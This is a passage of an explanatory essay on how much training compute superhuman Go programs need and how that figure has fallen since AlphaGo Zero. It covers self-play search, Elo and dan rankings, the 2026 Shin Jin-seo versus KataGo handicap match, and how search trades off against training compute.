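# The training compute needed for superhuman Go, and how it has fallen since AlphaGo Zero

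## How a Go program learns from self-play, and where the compute goes

For years, the best programs for Go, a two-player board game from East Asia, played only as well as strong amateurs. Specialists thought grandmaster-level play was at least a decade away, according to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020). Then AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat a professional in 2015 and one of the world's best players in 2016. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became stronger than any human after learning only from games against itself, using roughly 3×10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications. A program's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce it, including those used for self-play games.

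Other programs have since reached comparable strength with far less training compute. This drop mostly reflects better training methods, plus any shortcuts the newer programs take. The rules of Go haven't changed, and faster chips can't explain the drop because compute is measured in operations (FLOP), not hours or dollars. Understanding it requires knowing how a Go program uses its compute.

### The game and its scoring

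Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections, or points, of a 19×19 grid. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines form a group, and the opponent captures and removes the whole group by filling the last empty point next to it. No move may recreate an earlier position. Each player tries to control more of the board than the other by occupying points and by surrounding empty ones, which count as that player's territory. Black moves first, so White receives compensation called komi, typically 7.5 points. A game lasts about 200 to 300 moves if neither player resigns.

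*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the original AlphaGo paper, uses rounder and somewhat lower figures of about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game. These still give 250^150 possible sequences, or about 10^360, which is too many for any computer to go through.

Two people end a game by passing in turn and then agreeing which stones are dead, meaning that the opponent could certainly capture them if play continued. They remove those stones without playing out the captures, or resume the game if they disagree. A computer needs a rule that requires no judgement, so nearly all Go programs train on some version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which John Tromp and Bill Taylor set out on the web page *The game of Go*. Two consecutive passes end the game. Each player then scores one point for every stone of their colour on the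 board, and one for every empty point from which paths of adjacent empty points lead only to their colour.

The difference matters when dead stones are still on the board at the end of the game. Suppose Black has walled off a corner of 20 points with one dead white stone inside. Two humans would remove the stone and give Black all 20. Under the basic Tromp-Taylor rules, White gets a point for the stone, and the 19 empty points, if they all connect, count for neither player because they reach both colours. Black therefore has to play the moves to capture the stone before passing. Tromp's page includes an amendment that lets human players agree on removals after two passes, but a program in training doesn't use it.

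AlphaGo Zero trained under Tromp-Taylor scoring and played its matches under Chinese rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that they trained with Tromp-Taylor because human scoring is not well defined if a game stops before the boundaries between territories are settled. Adversaries of Go bots have since exploited the difference between the two scoring methods.

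### The policy and value networks

Go has too many legal moves per turn, and too many turns per game, for a program to search every possible future. AlphaGo used a separate neural network for each problem. The policy network gives a probability for every legal move in a position, so the search can concentrate on a handful of them. The value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search can stop long before the end of the game. In the interview *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, compares this estimate to the judgment of a strong player who glances at a board and knows within seconds that the game is lost.

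The first AlphaGo had separate policy and value networks. Its policy network trained on 30 million positions from games people had played on KGS, an online Go server, and learned to predict the human's move 57% of the time. AlphaGo Zero has a single network with two outputs, or heads. Its input is a 19×19 image of the board with 17 layers, which record where each side's stones stood over the last eight positions and whose turn it is. The policy head returns 362 probabilities, one for each point and one for passing. The value head returns a number between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and +1 (a certain win).

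The AlphaGo Zero team trained several network designs on one fixed set of self-play games and compared the resulting players on the Elo scale, where a 200-point gap means that the stronger side wins about 75% of the time. Switching to a residual network, a design from image recognition whose layers add corrections to their input, added over 600 points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added around 600 more. Because every design was trained on the same games, these gains are a small example of better design substituting for more data.

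### One visit of the tree search

To choose a move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of likely continuations from the current position. Each step of the search is called a visit (some papers use "simulation" or "playout"). A visit has four parts.

Selection comes first. The program walks down the tree from the current position, and at every position on the way it takes the move *a* with the highest score:

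$$\text{score}(a) = V(a) + c \, P(a) \, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Here V(a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached so far below that move, P(a) is the policy head's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of earlier visits to it, and the sum runs over all the moves in that position. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, uses 1.1 for the open-source program KataGo. The second term is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high policy probability and shrinks as the search visits them more.

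The walk ends when it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The program adds that position to the tree (expansion), then runs the network on it once to get a value and probabilities for the possible next moves (evaluation). It then carries the value back up the path (backup), adding one visit to each move's count and updating the move's average value. The sign of the value flips at each level because what is good for Black is bad for White.

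Take a position with three sensible moves after 16 visits, with *c* = 1.1. The numbers are invented.

| Move | P | N | V | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.20 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Move C has the lowest average and the lowest probability, but it gets the 17th visit because the search has visited it only once. Suppose the network values the new position below C at +0.40 for the player choosing. C's average rises to 0.20 and its score to about 0.50, so the 18th visit also goes to C. If the network had returned −0.40 instead, C's average would have dropped to −0.20 and its score to about 0.10, and the search would have gone back to A. Over hundreds of visits, this rule concentrates the search on the moves whose averages stay high. In a match, the program then plays the move with the most visits.

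To evaluate a new position, the first AlphaGo also finished the game from there with a fast, crude policy, and averaged the result of that rollout with the value network's estimate. AlphaGo Zero dropped rollouts, which makes its compute easier to count, since each visit takes about one network evaluation.

### From search to training data

After 1,600 visits, the counts in the example might be 300 for A, 100 for B and 1,200 for C. Dividing by the total gives a new probability distribution over moves: 0.19, 0.06 and 0.75. The network alone gave 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The search usually picks much stronger moves than the network alone because it applies the same network 1,600 times to positions further ahead in the game, and self-play training depends on this improvement.

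The program plays both sides of a game and runs a search at every turn. For each position it stores the search distribution π and, once the game is over, the result *z*, which is +1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 if not. Training then adjusts the network's weights so that its own outputs, the probabilities *p* and the value *v*, come closer to these targets. For one position the quantity to minimise is

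$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a) \log p(a)$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. In the example the second part stands at 1.41 before training, and would bottom out at 0.70 if the network reproduced the search distribution exactly. With the updated network the same 1,600 visits start from better guesses and reach further, so the next batch of games yields better targets. Then the cycle repeats. KataGo runs the same basic loop, with a policy head that mimics the search and a value head that predicts the winner, as *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes, though Wu changed many of its details.

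The program also has to vary its moves, or it would play the same game over and over. AlphaGo Zero picks its first 30 moves at random in proportion to the visit counts, and mixes noise into the policy probabilities at the root of each search so that the search may try any legal move.

The search gives every position its own target, which is its main advantage over simply rewarding wins. In Jang's toy example, two equal players play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one wins 51 to 49 because of a single better move in one game. A method that reinforces whatever the winner did has one useful example among almost 30,000 uninformative moves. That method can still work with enough games, as Jang grants, but the search proposes a better move at each of those positions, including the ones in lost games.

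The proposal is not guaranteed to be better, because the search depends on the value estimates at the tips of its tree. Jang explains that if the bots always resign early, the training data lack finished positions, the value head gets worse at evaluating them, and its errors spread up the tree. Too few visits can also make the proposal unreliable. At the start of training, both heads output noise, so the search has no sound estimates to use. Training can still get started because finished games have real winners, which lets the value head learn something even from random play. Jang estimates that about 50,000 random games on a 9×9 board are enough for a pretty good value function.

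Still, learning from self-play works in practice. For comparison, the AlphaGo Zero team trained a network with the same architecture on human games. That network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught one was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

The value head gets less training signal than the policy head. It gets what Wu calls "only one noisy binary result per entire game". The positions in a game all share that result, and each differs from the next by one stone. When the first AlphaGo team trained a value network on complete human games, the network memorised outcomes, with an error of 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. The team fixed this by generating 30 million self-play games and taking one position from each, after which the two errors were 0.226 and 0.234. This kind of learning therefore needs many fresh games.

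### Why playing the games costs so much more than learning from them

AlphaGo Zero's three-day run played 4.9 million games with 1,600 visits per move. Its network trained on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or 1.43 billion positions. At 200 moves a game, self-play produced about 980 million positions, so training used each one about one and a half times on average. Training on a position takes roughly three times as much compute as evaluating it, because training also requires calculating gradients. A typical position therefore took about 1,600 network evaluations to produce and the equivalent of four or five to learn from. Self-play used several hundred times as much compute as training, though the exact ratio depends on the assumed length of a game.

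Most of the overhead also comes from playing games. After every 1,000 training steps, AlphaGo Zero's latest network played 400 games against the best network so far, and replaced it for generating self-play data only if it won more than 55% of them. Over the three-day run, this added about 280,000 test games, nearly 6% of the number of self-play games.

Hardware allocations also show that self-play takes most of the compute. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero, a more general successor that also learned chess and shogi, used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games and 64 to train the network. The 64 were of a newer generation, so the 78-to-1 ratio of chips overstates the ratio of computing power. KataGo's main run is a cleaner comparison because all its chips were V100 GPUs.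 It used 16 and later 24 to play games, two to test new networks, and one or two for training. Self-play took most of the GPUs even though KataGo reused its data more, about four times per position.

The training compute of such a program is approximately the number of games, times the moves per game, times the visits per move, times the compute per network evaluation. To train with less compute, a program has to reduce at least one of these factors or learn more from each game.

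### The AlphaGo versions

AlphaGo Fan beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2 dan professional, 5–0 on 5–9 October 2015. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, and in May 2017 AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0 in Wuzhen, as Plaat records. All three versions first learned from human games. Master had the same architecture and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but still used human games and some handcrafted inputs. Only AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and the rules alone. After three days of training it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, and a larger network trained for 40 days beat Master 89–11. Silver and colleagues report no match between AlphaGo Zero and a human, so the evidence that it is superhuman comes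 from its wins over earlier programs that had beaten top professionals.

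## Setting the bar: what "superhuman" and "9 dan" mean for a machine

The compute needed to train a superhuman Go program depends heavily on which level of play counts as superhuman. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero's first training run overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. The second run, which produced a program that beat AlphaGo Master, lasted 40 days and played 29 million games with a network twice as deep. If the first run played its games at a steady rate, the second used more than 20 times as much compute as those 36 hours. Any estimate of how far the compute requirement has fallen since then must therefore use the same level of play for every program.

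The usual benchmarks for a Go program's strength are an amateur dan rank on a Go server, a professional dan rank, an Elo rating on the human list, a match win over a top player, a win while giving handicap stones, and equal strength to a particular bot.

### Amateur and professional dan

Go has two scales of dan ranks, one for amateurs and one for professionals. Amateur beginners start at about 30 kyu and work down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan to about 7 dan for the strongest players. One amateur rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, which is a free move for the weaker player at the start. The professional scale runs from 1 dan to 9 dan in much smaller steps. Traditionally, a professional 9 dan was only two or three stones stronger than a professional 1 dan.

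A server rank is the easiest grade for a bot to get, because the bot can play thousands of games against strangers and the server updates its rank from the results. But each server grades players against its own users, so a player's rank can differ from one server to another. One British player who posts in *Lee Sedol v HanDol*, a thread on the forum Life in 19×19, lists himself as 4 dan in Britain, 4 dan on the server KGS and 7 dan on the server OGS. Server games also tend to be fast, which favours machines, and server ranks stop at or near 9 dan.

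Professional 9 dan has different problems as a bar. Professional associations award it for results, such as a run of tournament wins or a major title, and nobody loses it when their play declines. Wang Xinghao, now China's top-ranked player, reached both 8 dan and 9 dan in 2023, when he was 19. He shares the rank with retired champions who are decades older and would have little chance against him. It is also the highest rank, so a program three stones stronger than every 9 dan professional would still be 9 dan.

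A claim that a program "beat a 9 dan" means even less without the terms of the game. *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* notes that programs had beaten 9 dan players before AlphaGo, but with a head start of four or five stones.

In 2016, the Korea Baduk Association, which governs professional Go in South Korea, gave AlphaGo an honorary 9 dan rank for its five-game match against a single opponent, Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were both far stronger than the version that played that match, but no dan rank could reflect the difference.

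### What an Elo rating predicts

The Elo scale has no top. The ratings R of two players predict how often one beats the other:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by 10. AlphaGo Zero has a published rating of 5,185, and AlphaGo Master has 4,858. The gap of 327 points gives odds of 10^(327/400), or 6.6 to 1, so Zero should win 87% of their games. It won 89 games in their 100-game match, which is close to the prediction even though the match had two-hour time limits and the ratings came from games at five seconds a move.

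(Silver and colleagues print the formula with *e* in place of 10. That version would give the stronger player only 62% for a 200-point gap, whereas they say 75%. The base-10 version gives 76%, so the printed formula is probably a slip.)

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating in a pool changes none of the predictions. Ratings from two pools are therefore comparable only if members of the two pools have played each other, preferably often.

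Bots rarely play serious even games against professionals, so they can't get a rating on the human list, and most published bot ratings come from games against other bots. A rating on the human list would be a good bar because professionals play each other all year, which bases their ratings on many games. A bot rated 300 points above the top professional should beat that player about 85% of the time.

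### Why AlphaGo's ratings don't fit on the human list

These are the ratings that Silver and colleagues published for the four versions of AlphaGo, with the win rates that the Elo formula predicts from them:

| Version | Elo rating | Predicted win rate against the next version down |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40-day run) | 5,185 | 87% |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 99.8% |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 97% |
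| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | – |

These ratings look like human ratings. On a popular unofficial list of professionals, the former world number one Ke Jie peaked at around 3,750, and only Shin Jin-seo, the current number one, has passed 3,800. If the two scales were the same, AlphaGo Lee would be about as good as Ke Jie, and AlphaGo Zero would lose to Shin about once in 2,000 games.

Neither conclusion is safe. The AlphaGo team tied its rating scale to human players by including AlphaGo Fan's match against Fan Hui and AlphaGo Lee's match against Lee Sedol, because the ratings would otherwise have been "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". But each match had only five games. Lee Sedol's 4–1 loss suggests that AlphaGo Lee was about 240 points stronger than he was, with a 95% confidence interval from 160 points weaker to more than 900 points stronger. Master and Zero are rated 1,100 to 1,450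 points above AlphaGo Lee, based on games between programs.

Self-play bias arises because a program that trains against its own earlier versions learns to exploit their particular mistakes, which differ from the mistakes people make. The program can therefore gain several hundred rating points against other versions of itself but rather fewer against a human professional.

AlphaGo Master's 60 straight online wins against professionals are better evidence of its strength relative to humans than its rating is, and Silver and colleagues don't list them among the games used to calculate the ratings. If the games were independent, Master would very probably win at least 95% of such games. That puts it at least 500 Elo points above the professionals it faced, at the fast pace of online play.

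AlphaGo Zero has no such record, so the case that it was superhuman relies on its games against Master, the version of AlphaGo that beat Ke Jie in May 2017. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Katja Grace (2020) uses those games to date superhuman play to 2017. Zero won 89 of 100 games against Master, so Grace argues that if Master would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke, Zero would have won more than half.

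This is the Elo formula in another form. Elo assumes that odds multiply along a chain, and 89:11 times 11:89 is 1:1. The 11% threshold is so low, given AlphaGo's 3–0 win over Ke and the 60 online games, that Grace's conclusion would hold even if that assumption were far off, though such an error would undermine a close comparison.

The assumption fails completely when players form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 90% of the time. The best-fitting Elo ratings are equal, so the formula predicts 50% for every pairing and is wrong by 40 percentage points each time. This kind of cycle exists in Go, where researchers trained an adversary that beats KataGo by provoking a specific error. An ordinary amateur beats the adversary, and KataGo beats the amateur, so no set of ratings can describe all three players.

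### Beating the best human, and giving stones

A match against a top professional compares a program with humans directly, and it is what most people have in mind when they call a program superhuman. But such matches are short, so AlphaGo's three wins over Ke Jie, taken alone, are still compatible with a program that would win only 37% of its games against him. The matches are also expensive and rare, and the opponent changes from one decade to the next. Once a program wins every even game, further wins don't show how far ahead it is.

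Handicap stones extend the scale. In a two-stone game, Black places two stones before White's first move, and White's compensation, called komi, also changes. In an August 2026 interview with the game designer Frank Lantz, the Go teacher Nate Morse says that two stones with half a point of komi give Black a lead of about 18 points, and that one full stone is worth about 14 points. If White gets the normal 7.5 points of komi instead, Black's lead shrinks by seven points, although people still call the game a two-stone handicap.

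Lee Sedol played on those less generous terms against HanDol, a South Korean program, in December 2019. He won the first game, then lost one even game and another with two stones. His win is weak evidence about bots in general, because HanDol missed a capture. One poster in *Lee Sedol v HanDol* found that Leela Zero, an open-source program, detects the capture after a few thousand playouts.

Other bots have done much better when giving two stones. FineArt, a program that professionals can challenge on the Fox server, wins about 90% of its two-stone games against them, according to Morse, and slightly less against the very best. Those are casual games at a minute a move. 김 (2026) reports in *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* that KataGo won nearly all its two-stone practice games against professionals, and that many professionals lost with three stones and some with four.

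Today's bots may already be near the top of the handicap scale. Morse thinks KataGo is within one stone of perfect play, since top bots can barely beat each other and their games are decided by fractions of a point. This is an expert's guess that nobody can check without solving Go. If he is right, a perfect player could give Shin only about one stone more than KataGo can now, and handicaps won't distinguish future bots very well.

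### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo, July 2026

A serious handicap match with prize money took place in Seoul in July 2026, on the tenth anniversary of Lee Sedol's match. Shin took two stones against KataGo and won 2–1. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* gives the dates and scores:

| Game | Date | Winner | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo | Shin resigned | 245 |
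| 2 | 19 July | Shin | 4.5 points | 290 |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin | 11.5 points | 221 |

White's komi was half a point, so Shin started each game about 18 points ahead. He had five hours per game and then one 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, as Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨* reports. The Go server Tygem ran the program on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that it could examine 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. KataGo had to stop computing whenever it was Shin's turn, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

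It is less certain whether KataGo used its handicap mode, in which it plays aggressive moves that a weaker opponent is likely to misread. Its developers trained this mode by pitting copies with a large search against copies with a small one. Morse understands that the mode was off or turned down, and says that the sponsors talked of switching it on next year. But on its second move of game 1, KataGo made a strange approach to a corner stone from three spaces away. Morse first took this as a sign that the mode was on, and he still considers the move extremely unlikely without it. Shin told Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, that the move probably lost KataGo a point but made a month of preparation useless.

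That preparation contributed a lot to the result. Shin says in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *알파고 이후 10년…‘인류 최강’ 신진서, AI와 ‘반상의 대결’* that before the organisers invited him, he had never lost to KataGo with three stones and never won with two. He started winning some two-stone games only once he practised for the match, which included weeks of studying KataGo. In game 2 he steered into one of the longest known corner sequences, which he had memorised with the help of AI. After 53 moves it had settled about a quarter of the board, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. This was legitimate Go, and Morse says none of it involved the known exploits against KataGo.

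Three games are too few to estimate a win rate precisely, since two wins out of three give a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 99%. Before the match Shin put his chances at about 10%, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026). If he meant each game, 10% was probably too low, because a player with those chances would win two or more out of three only 3% of the time. He was more specific in 박's *인류 최강 신진서, '2점 접바둑'으로 '최강 AI' 이길까*, giving himself under 10% if a fight broke out in the middle of the game and 60–70% or more if he could reach a quiet endgame. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that after the match he still would not say he could consistently beat KataGo with two stones.

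The final margins make Shin look closer to KataGo's strength than he is. He began game 3 about 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5, so he lost only seven points. Morse rejects the idea that Shin could therefore almost hold KataGo in an even game, even though seven points is about what Black gets from moving first without komi. A player with a big lead gives points away on purpose to keep the position simple, and KataGo, as Shin remarked, doesn't gamble when it is behind. Shin says that without the lead he would have to start fights and create complications, and he regards an even game as unwinnable for now.

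Based on this evidence, I think KataGo under these conditions is probably two to three stones stronger than Shin and three to four stones stronger than many other professionals.

Before the match, some analysts had suggested that as many as six handicap stones might be needed, but that now looks far too high, at least for Shin.

The human standard has risen too. Chosun Online reports an estimate that the AlphaGo of 2016 would need three stones to play today's KataGo on equal terms. Shin managed with two. Taken at face value, these handicaps make the best human of 2026 stronger than the program that beat the best-known human of 2016. The comparison may well be wrong, because it again relies on a third player and one of the handicaps is only an estimate. Still, a program that just matches AlphaGo Lee can't safely count as superhuman today.

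### A bar that other people can use

A fixed bot doesn't improve with study or get older, and it can play hundreds of games for the price of the electricity. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so new programs can't play it, but anyone can download KataGo. The most practical test is therefore to play against a reference opponent, one fixed bot with fixed search settings, and use the human evidence to show that this opponent is strong enough.

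"Superhuman" can then mean that the program would win more than half of its even games against the best living professional at slow time limits. KataGo as it played in Seoul easily meets this definition, since it was competitive while giving Shin two stones. The same network with a much smaller search is weaker and might not meet it, so the definition should include the search settings.

| Item | Specification |
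|---|---|
| Opponent | One KataGo network, with its exact file name and software version |
| Link to humans | Results against top professionals, even or at a stated handicap, with the same network and a similar search |
| Rules | 19×19 board, even game, Chinese-style area scoring, 7.5 points of komi, dead stones captured before the final passes |
| Openings | 200 different openings, each played twice with colours swapped |
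| Search budget | A fixed number of visits per move for each side, no computing on the opponent's turn, handicap mode off |
| Time | No clock if visits are fixed; otherwise seconds per move and the exact hardware |
| Number of games | 400 |
| Result | Win rate with a 95% confidence interval |
| Cross-check | A smaller match against a strong bot from an unrelated training run |

Without the varied openings, two nearly deterministic programs could play the same game repeatedly, and 400 games would provide much less evidence than 400 different ones. The cross-check guards against cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and against a new program that has only learned to exploit the reference opponent.

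With 400 games between equal players, the confidence interval for the win rate is about 5 percentage points either way, or 35 Elo points. An equally strong network would pass AlphaGo Zero's 400-game test, which had a 55% threshold, only about 2% of the time. A bot counts as stronger than the reference opponent if its whole interval is above 50%, which requires 220 wins out of 400.

A claim of parity also needs a margin, because a short match rarely shows a real difference in strength. A 10–10 score over 20 games is consistent with a gap of up to about 170 Elo points in either direction. If "comparable" means no more than 50 points weaker, the lower bound of the confidence interval for the win rate must be above 43%, which requires at least 191 wins in 400 games.

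## Allowing for search at play time

The test above fixes the number of visits per move because a trained network's strength depends on how much it searches. With five seconds of search per move, the 40-day AlphaGo Zero has a rating of 5,185. Without search, when it simply plays the move to which its policy head gives the highest probability, Silver and colleagues rate it at 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan. Both players use the same weights and took the same compute to train, yet the Elo formula gives the one that searches odds of about 200,000 to 1. A figure for training compute therefore means little without a search budget, the number of visits or FLOP the program may use on each move.

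### How strength depends on visits

The original AlphaGo started from a lower level. In the 2016 paper by Silver and colleagues, its policy network alone is rated 1,517, between the programs Pachi (2 dan amateur on KGS) and Crazy Stone (6 dan amateur). The full program, which adds the value network, rollouts and tree search, is rated 2,890 on a single machine, about the same as the professional Fan Hui (2,908).

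*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* and its follow-up, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), estimate ratings for KataGo on the same scale as the human list. The highest rating on that list up to May 2024 was 3,877.

| Network | Visits per move | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 | 2,738 |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 5,124 |
| KataGo, hardened against adversaries, 2023 | 64 | 3,951 |
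| Vision transformer | 32,768 | 3,863 |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 3,974 |

With search, the 2022 network improves from weak professional to far beyond any human. The vision transformer, a network design borrowed from image recognition, also counts as superhuman, but only with about a thousand times as many visits as the hardened KataGo needs.

These ratings depend on a long chain of estimates that starts with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open-source version of AlphaZero. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) report in *ELF OpenGo* that the program beat four top-30 professionals 20–0, using about 80,000 visits per move on one GPU. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* assumes that such a program would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, which implies a rating of at least 4,245. A later ELF network was 150 points stronger, and KataGo's best 2019 network was about as strong as that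 one. Cutting KataGo's search from 80,000 visits to 1,600 lowers its rating by an estimated 834 points. The 2022 network without search won only 27 of 3,200 games against the 2019 network at 1,600 visits, so its rating is another 823 points lower, at 2,738.

The step in this chain that matters for training compute rates KataGo's 2019 network at 3,561 with 1,600 visits, below the top human's 3,845 at the time. The true figure could be much higher, since a program that beats the best human 99% of the time would also usually go 20–0, as ELF did. But ELF used 80,000 visits, so its record alone isn't enough to show that an equally good network is superhuman at 1,600.

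The 834 points gained from 50 times the search work out to about 150 per doubling, and the 2022 network's two ratings imply about 200. Tian and colleagues also found about 200 when ELF played itself with twice as much search on one side. The side with more search won 80–90% of games as White but only 55–75% as Black, and its advantage as Black nearly vanished at the largest searches, which went up to 25,600 visits. All of these results come from games between bots, so self-play bias may inflate them.

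A respectable win rate can therefore come from search alone. In 2016, the distributed version of AlphaGo won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, which differed only in hardware. In *AutoGo*, the code repository for his Go project, Jang also reports a 77% win rate for his best model against a recent KataGo network, but the repository's front page doesn't give either side's search budget.

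### AlphaGo's match hardware

The distributed AlphaGo used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, and the single machine had 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. The gains from adding chips soon became small. At two seconds per move, a second GPU on the single machine added 557 Elo points, while going from 176 to 280 GPUs in the distributed version added only 28.

AlphaGo Lee ran on 48 TPUs spread over many machines, while Master and Zero each needed one machine with four TPUs. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) chart the rated power of each version's chips, which falls from over 40,000 watts for AlphaGo Fan to about 10,000 for AlphaGo Lee and far less for Master and Zero. They attribute the drop at first to better hardware and more recently to better algorithms.

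AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee using a twelfth as many chips during play. A comparison of training compute alone would leave out that improvement. It also would not show whether a new program had made up for less training with a bigger search.

### Jones's experiments with Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how far search can replace training. He used Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Hex has simple rules and works at any board size, so he could make the game harder in small steps.

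Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing 1,024 games per pairing, searching 64 nodes per move. He anchored the ratings to MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Training them all took about 500 hours on consumer GPUs.

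For each board size, Jones looked at the best rating that any network reached with a given amount of training compute. As compute increases, this rating starts near random play, climbs, and levels off at perfect play. During the climb, ten times the compute adds about 500 Elo points on every board size. Doubling the compute adds about 150, enough to win 70% of games, which Jones rounds to two thirds. He points out that a player with twice the compute would win exactly two thirds of the time in a toy game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins.

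Each extra row and column on the board multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven, and the compute needed to improve on random play at all by four. Results on small boards predicted those on larger ones well, and the predictions improved as Jones included more board sizes.

Jones then varied the search on the 9×9 board from 1 node to 512. At a fixed playing strength, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the play-time compute needed by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single node. He had expected a much smaller increase in play-time compute to make up for a tenfold cut in training. His explanation is that a search only has to improve the choice in one position, while training has to improve the network across all of them.

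Suppose a new Go bot matches the reference opponent after a tenth of the training compute, but searches four times as much per move. At Jones's rate, a fourfold cut in search costs a factor of

$$4^{\log 10 / \log 15} = 4^{0.85} \approx 3.2$$

in training. With equal search, the bot would need 3.2 times the training it had, so its real saving is about threefold. For a gap as large as the one between 1,600 and 80,000 visits, the same formula gives a factor of 28.

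### Scaling laws in other games, and in Go

*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, by Villalobos and Atkinson, examines tree search as one of five techniques for trading training compute against inference compute, so the trade isn't unique to Hex. The size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, a five-in-a-row game whose board has rotating quarters. They too found that ratings rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute. But their exponent of 0.55 means that ten times the compute adds only 220 Elo points, less than half of what Jones found. They don't know why, though the games differ and Jones varied the depth of his networks as well as their width.

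Neumann and Gros also worked out the best network size for each training budget, which grows about fourfold when compute grows tenfold. AlphaGo Zero's network is far smaller than this trend suggests. If the trend held for Go, a network up to 100 times larger could have reached a higher rating for the same training compute. They are cautious about this because Go is a much bigger game and AlphaGo Zero uses a different type of network. Each visit also takes more compute with a larger network. When they gave all their Connect Four agents the same play-time compute, the larger networks had to search less, and the largest fell behind the trend.

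Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that in checkers and Oware, a board game played with seeds, networks played worse once they grew past a certain size. Both games tend to end in a fairly small set of positions, and the larger networks got better at those but worse at the early positions, which matter more. Go games end in far more varied positions, so Go may avoid this problem.

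Direct evidence on Go is thin. *Datasetv4 Scaling Laws* (2026), an experiment from Jang's project, trained four networks with 8 million to 964 million parameters on a fixed set of 6.6 million Go positions. All four reached almost the same lowest error on new positions, although the largest used 67 times as much compute as the smallest to get there. The larger networks had simply memorised the data. Self-play keeps producing new positions, so this result says little about it, and the experiment measured prediction error without any search. (Its FLOP totals also look far too low. They match a formula of six operations per parameter per position, but these networks apply each weight at every point of the board. The ratio of 67 is unaffected.)

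I expect the general pattern to carry over to 19×19 Go. Strength should rise steadily with each multiplication of training compute, and training and search should be partly interchangeable. I am much less confident that the numbers will carry over. In the earlier example, the new bot had four times the search, which I assume is worth 300 to 400 Elo points, as the Go results suggest. If ten times the training were worth 500 points, as in Hex, the extra search would replace a factor of 4 to 6 in training, and the tenfold saving would shrink to about twofold. If it were worth only 220 points, as in Connect Four, the search would replace a factor of more than 20, and the new bot would have learned less efficiently than the old one. So it is better to match the search budgets than to correct for the difference afterwards.

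### Setting the budget

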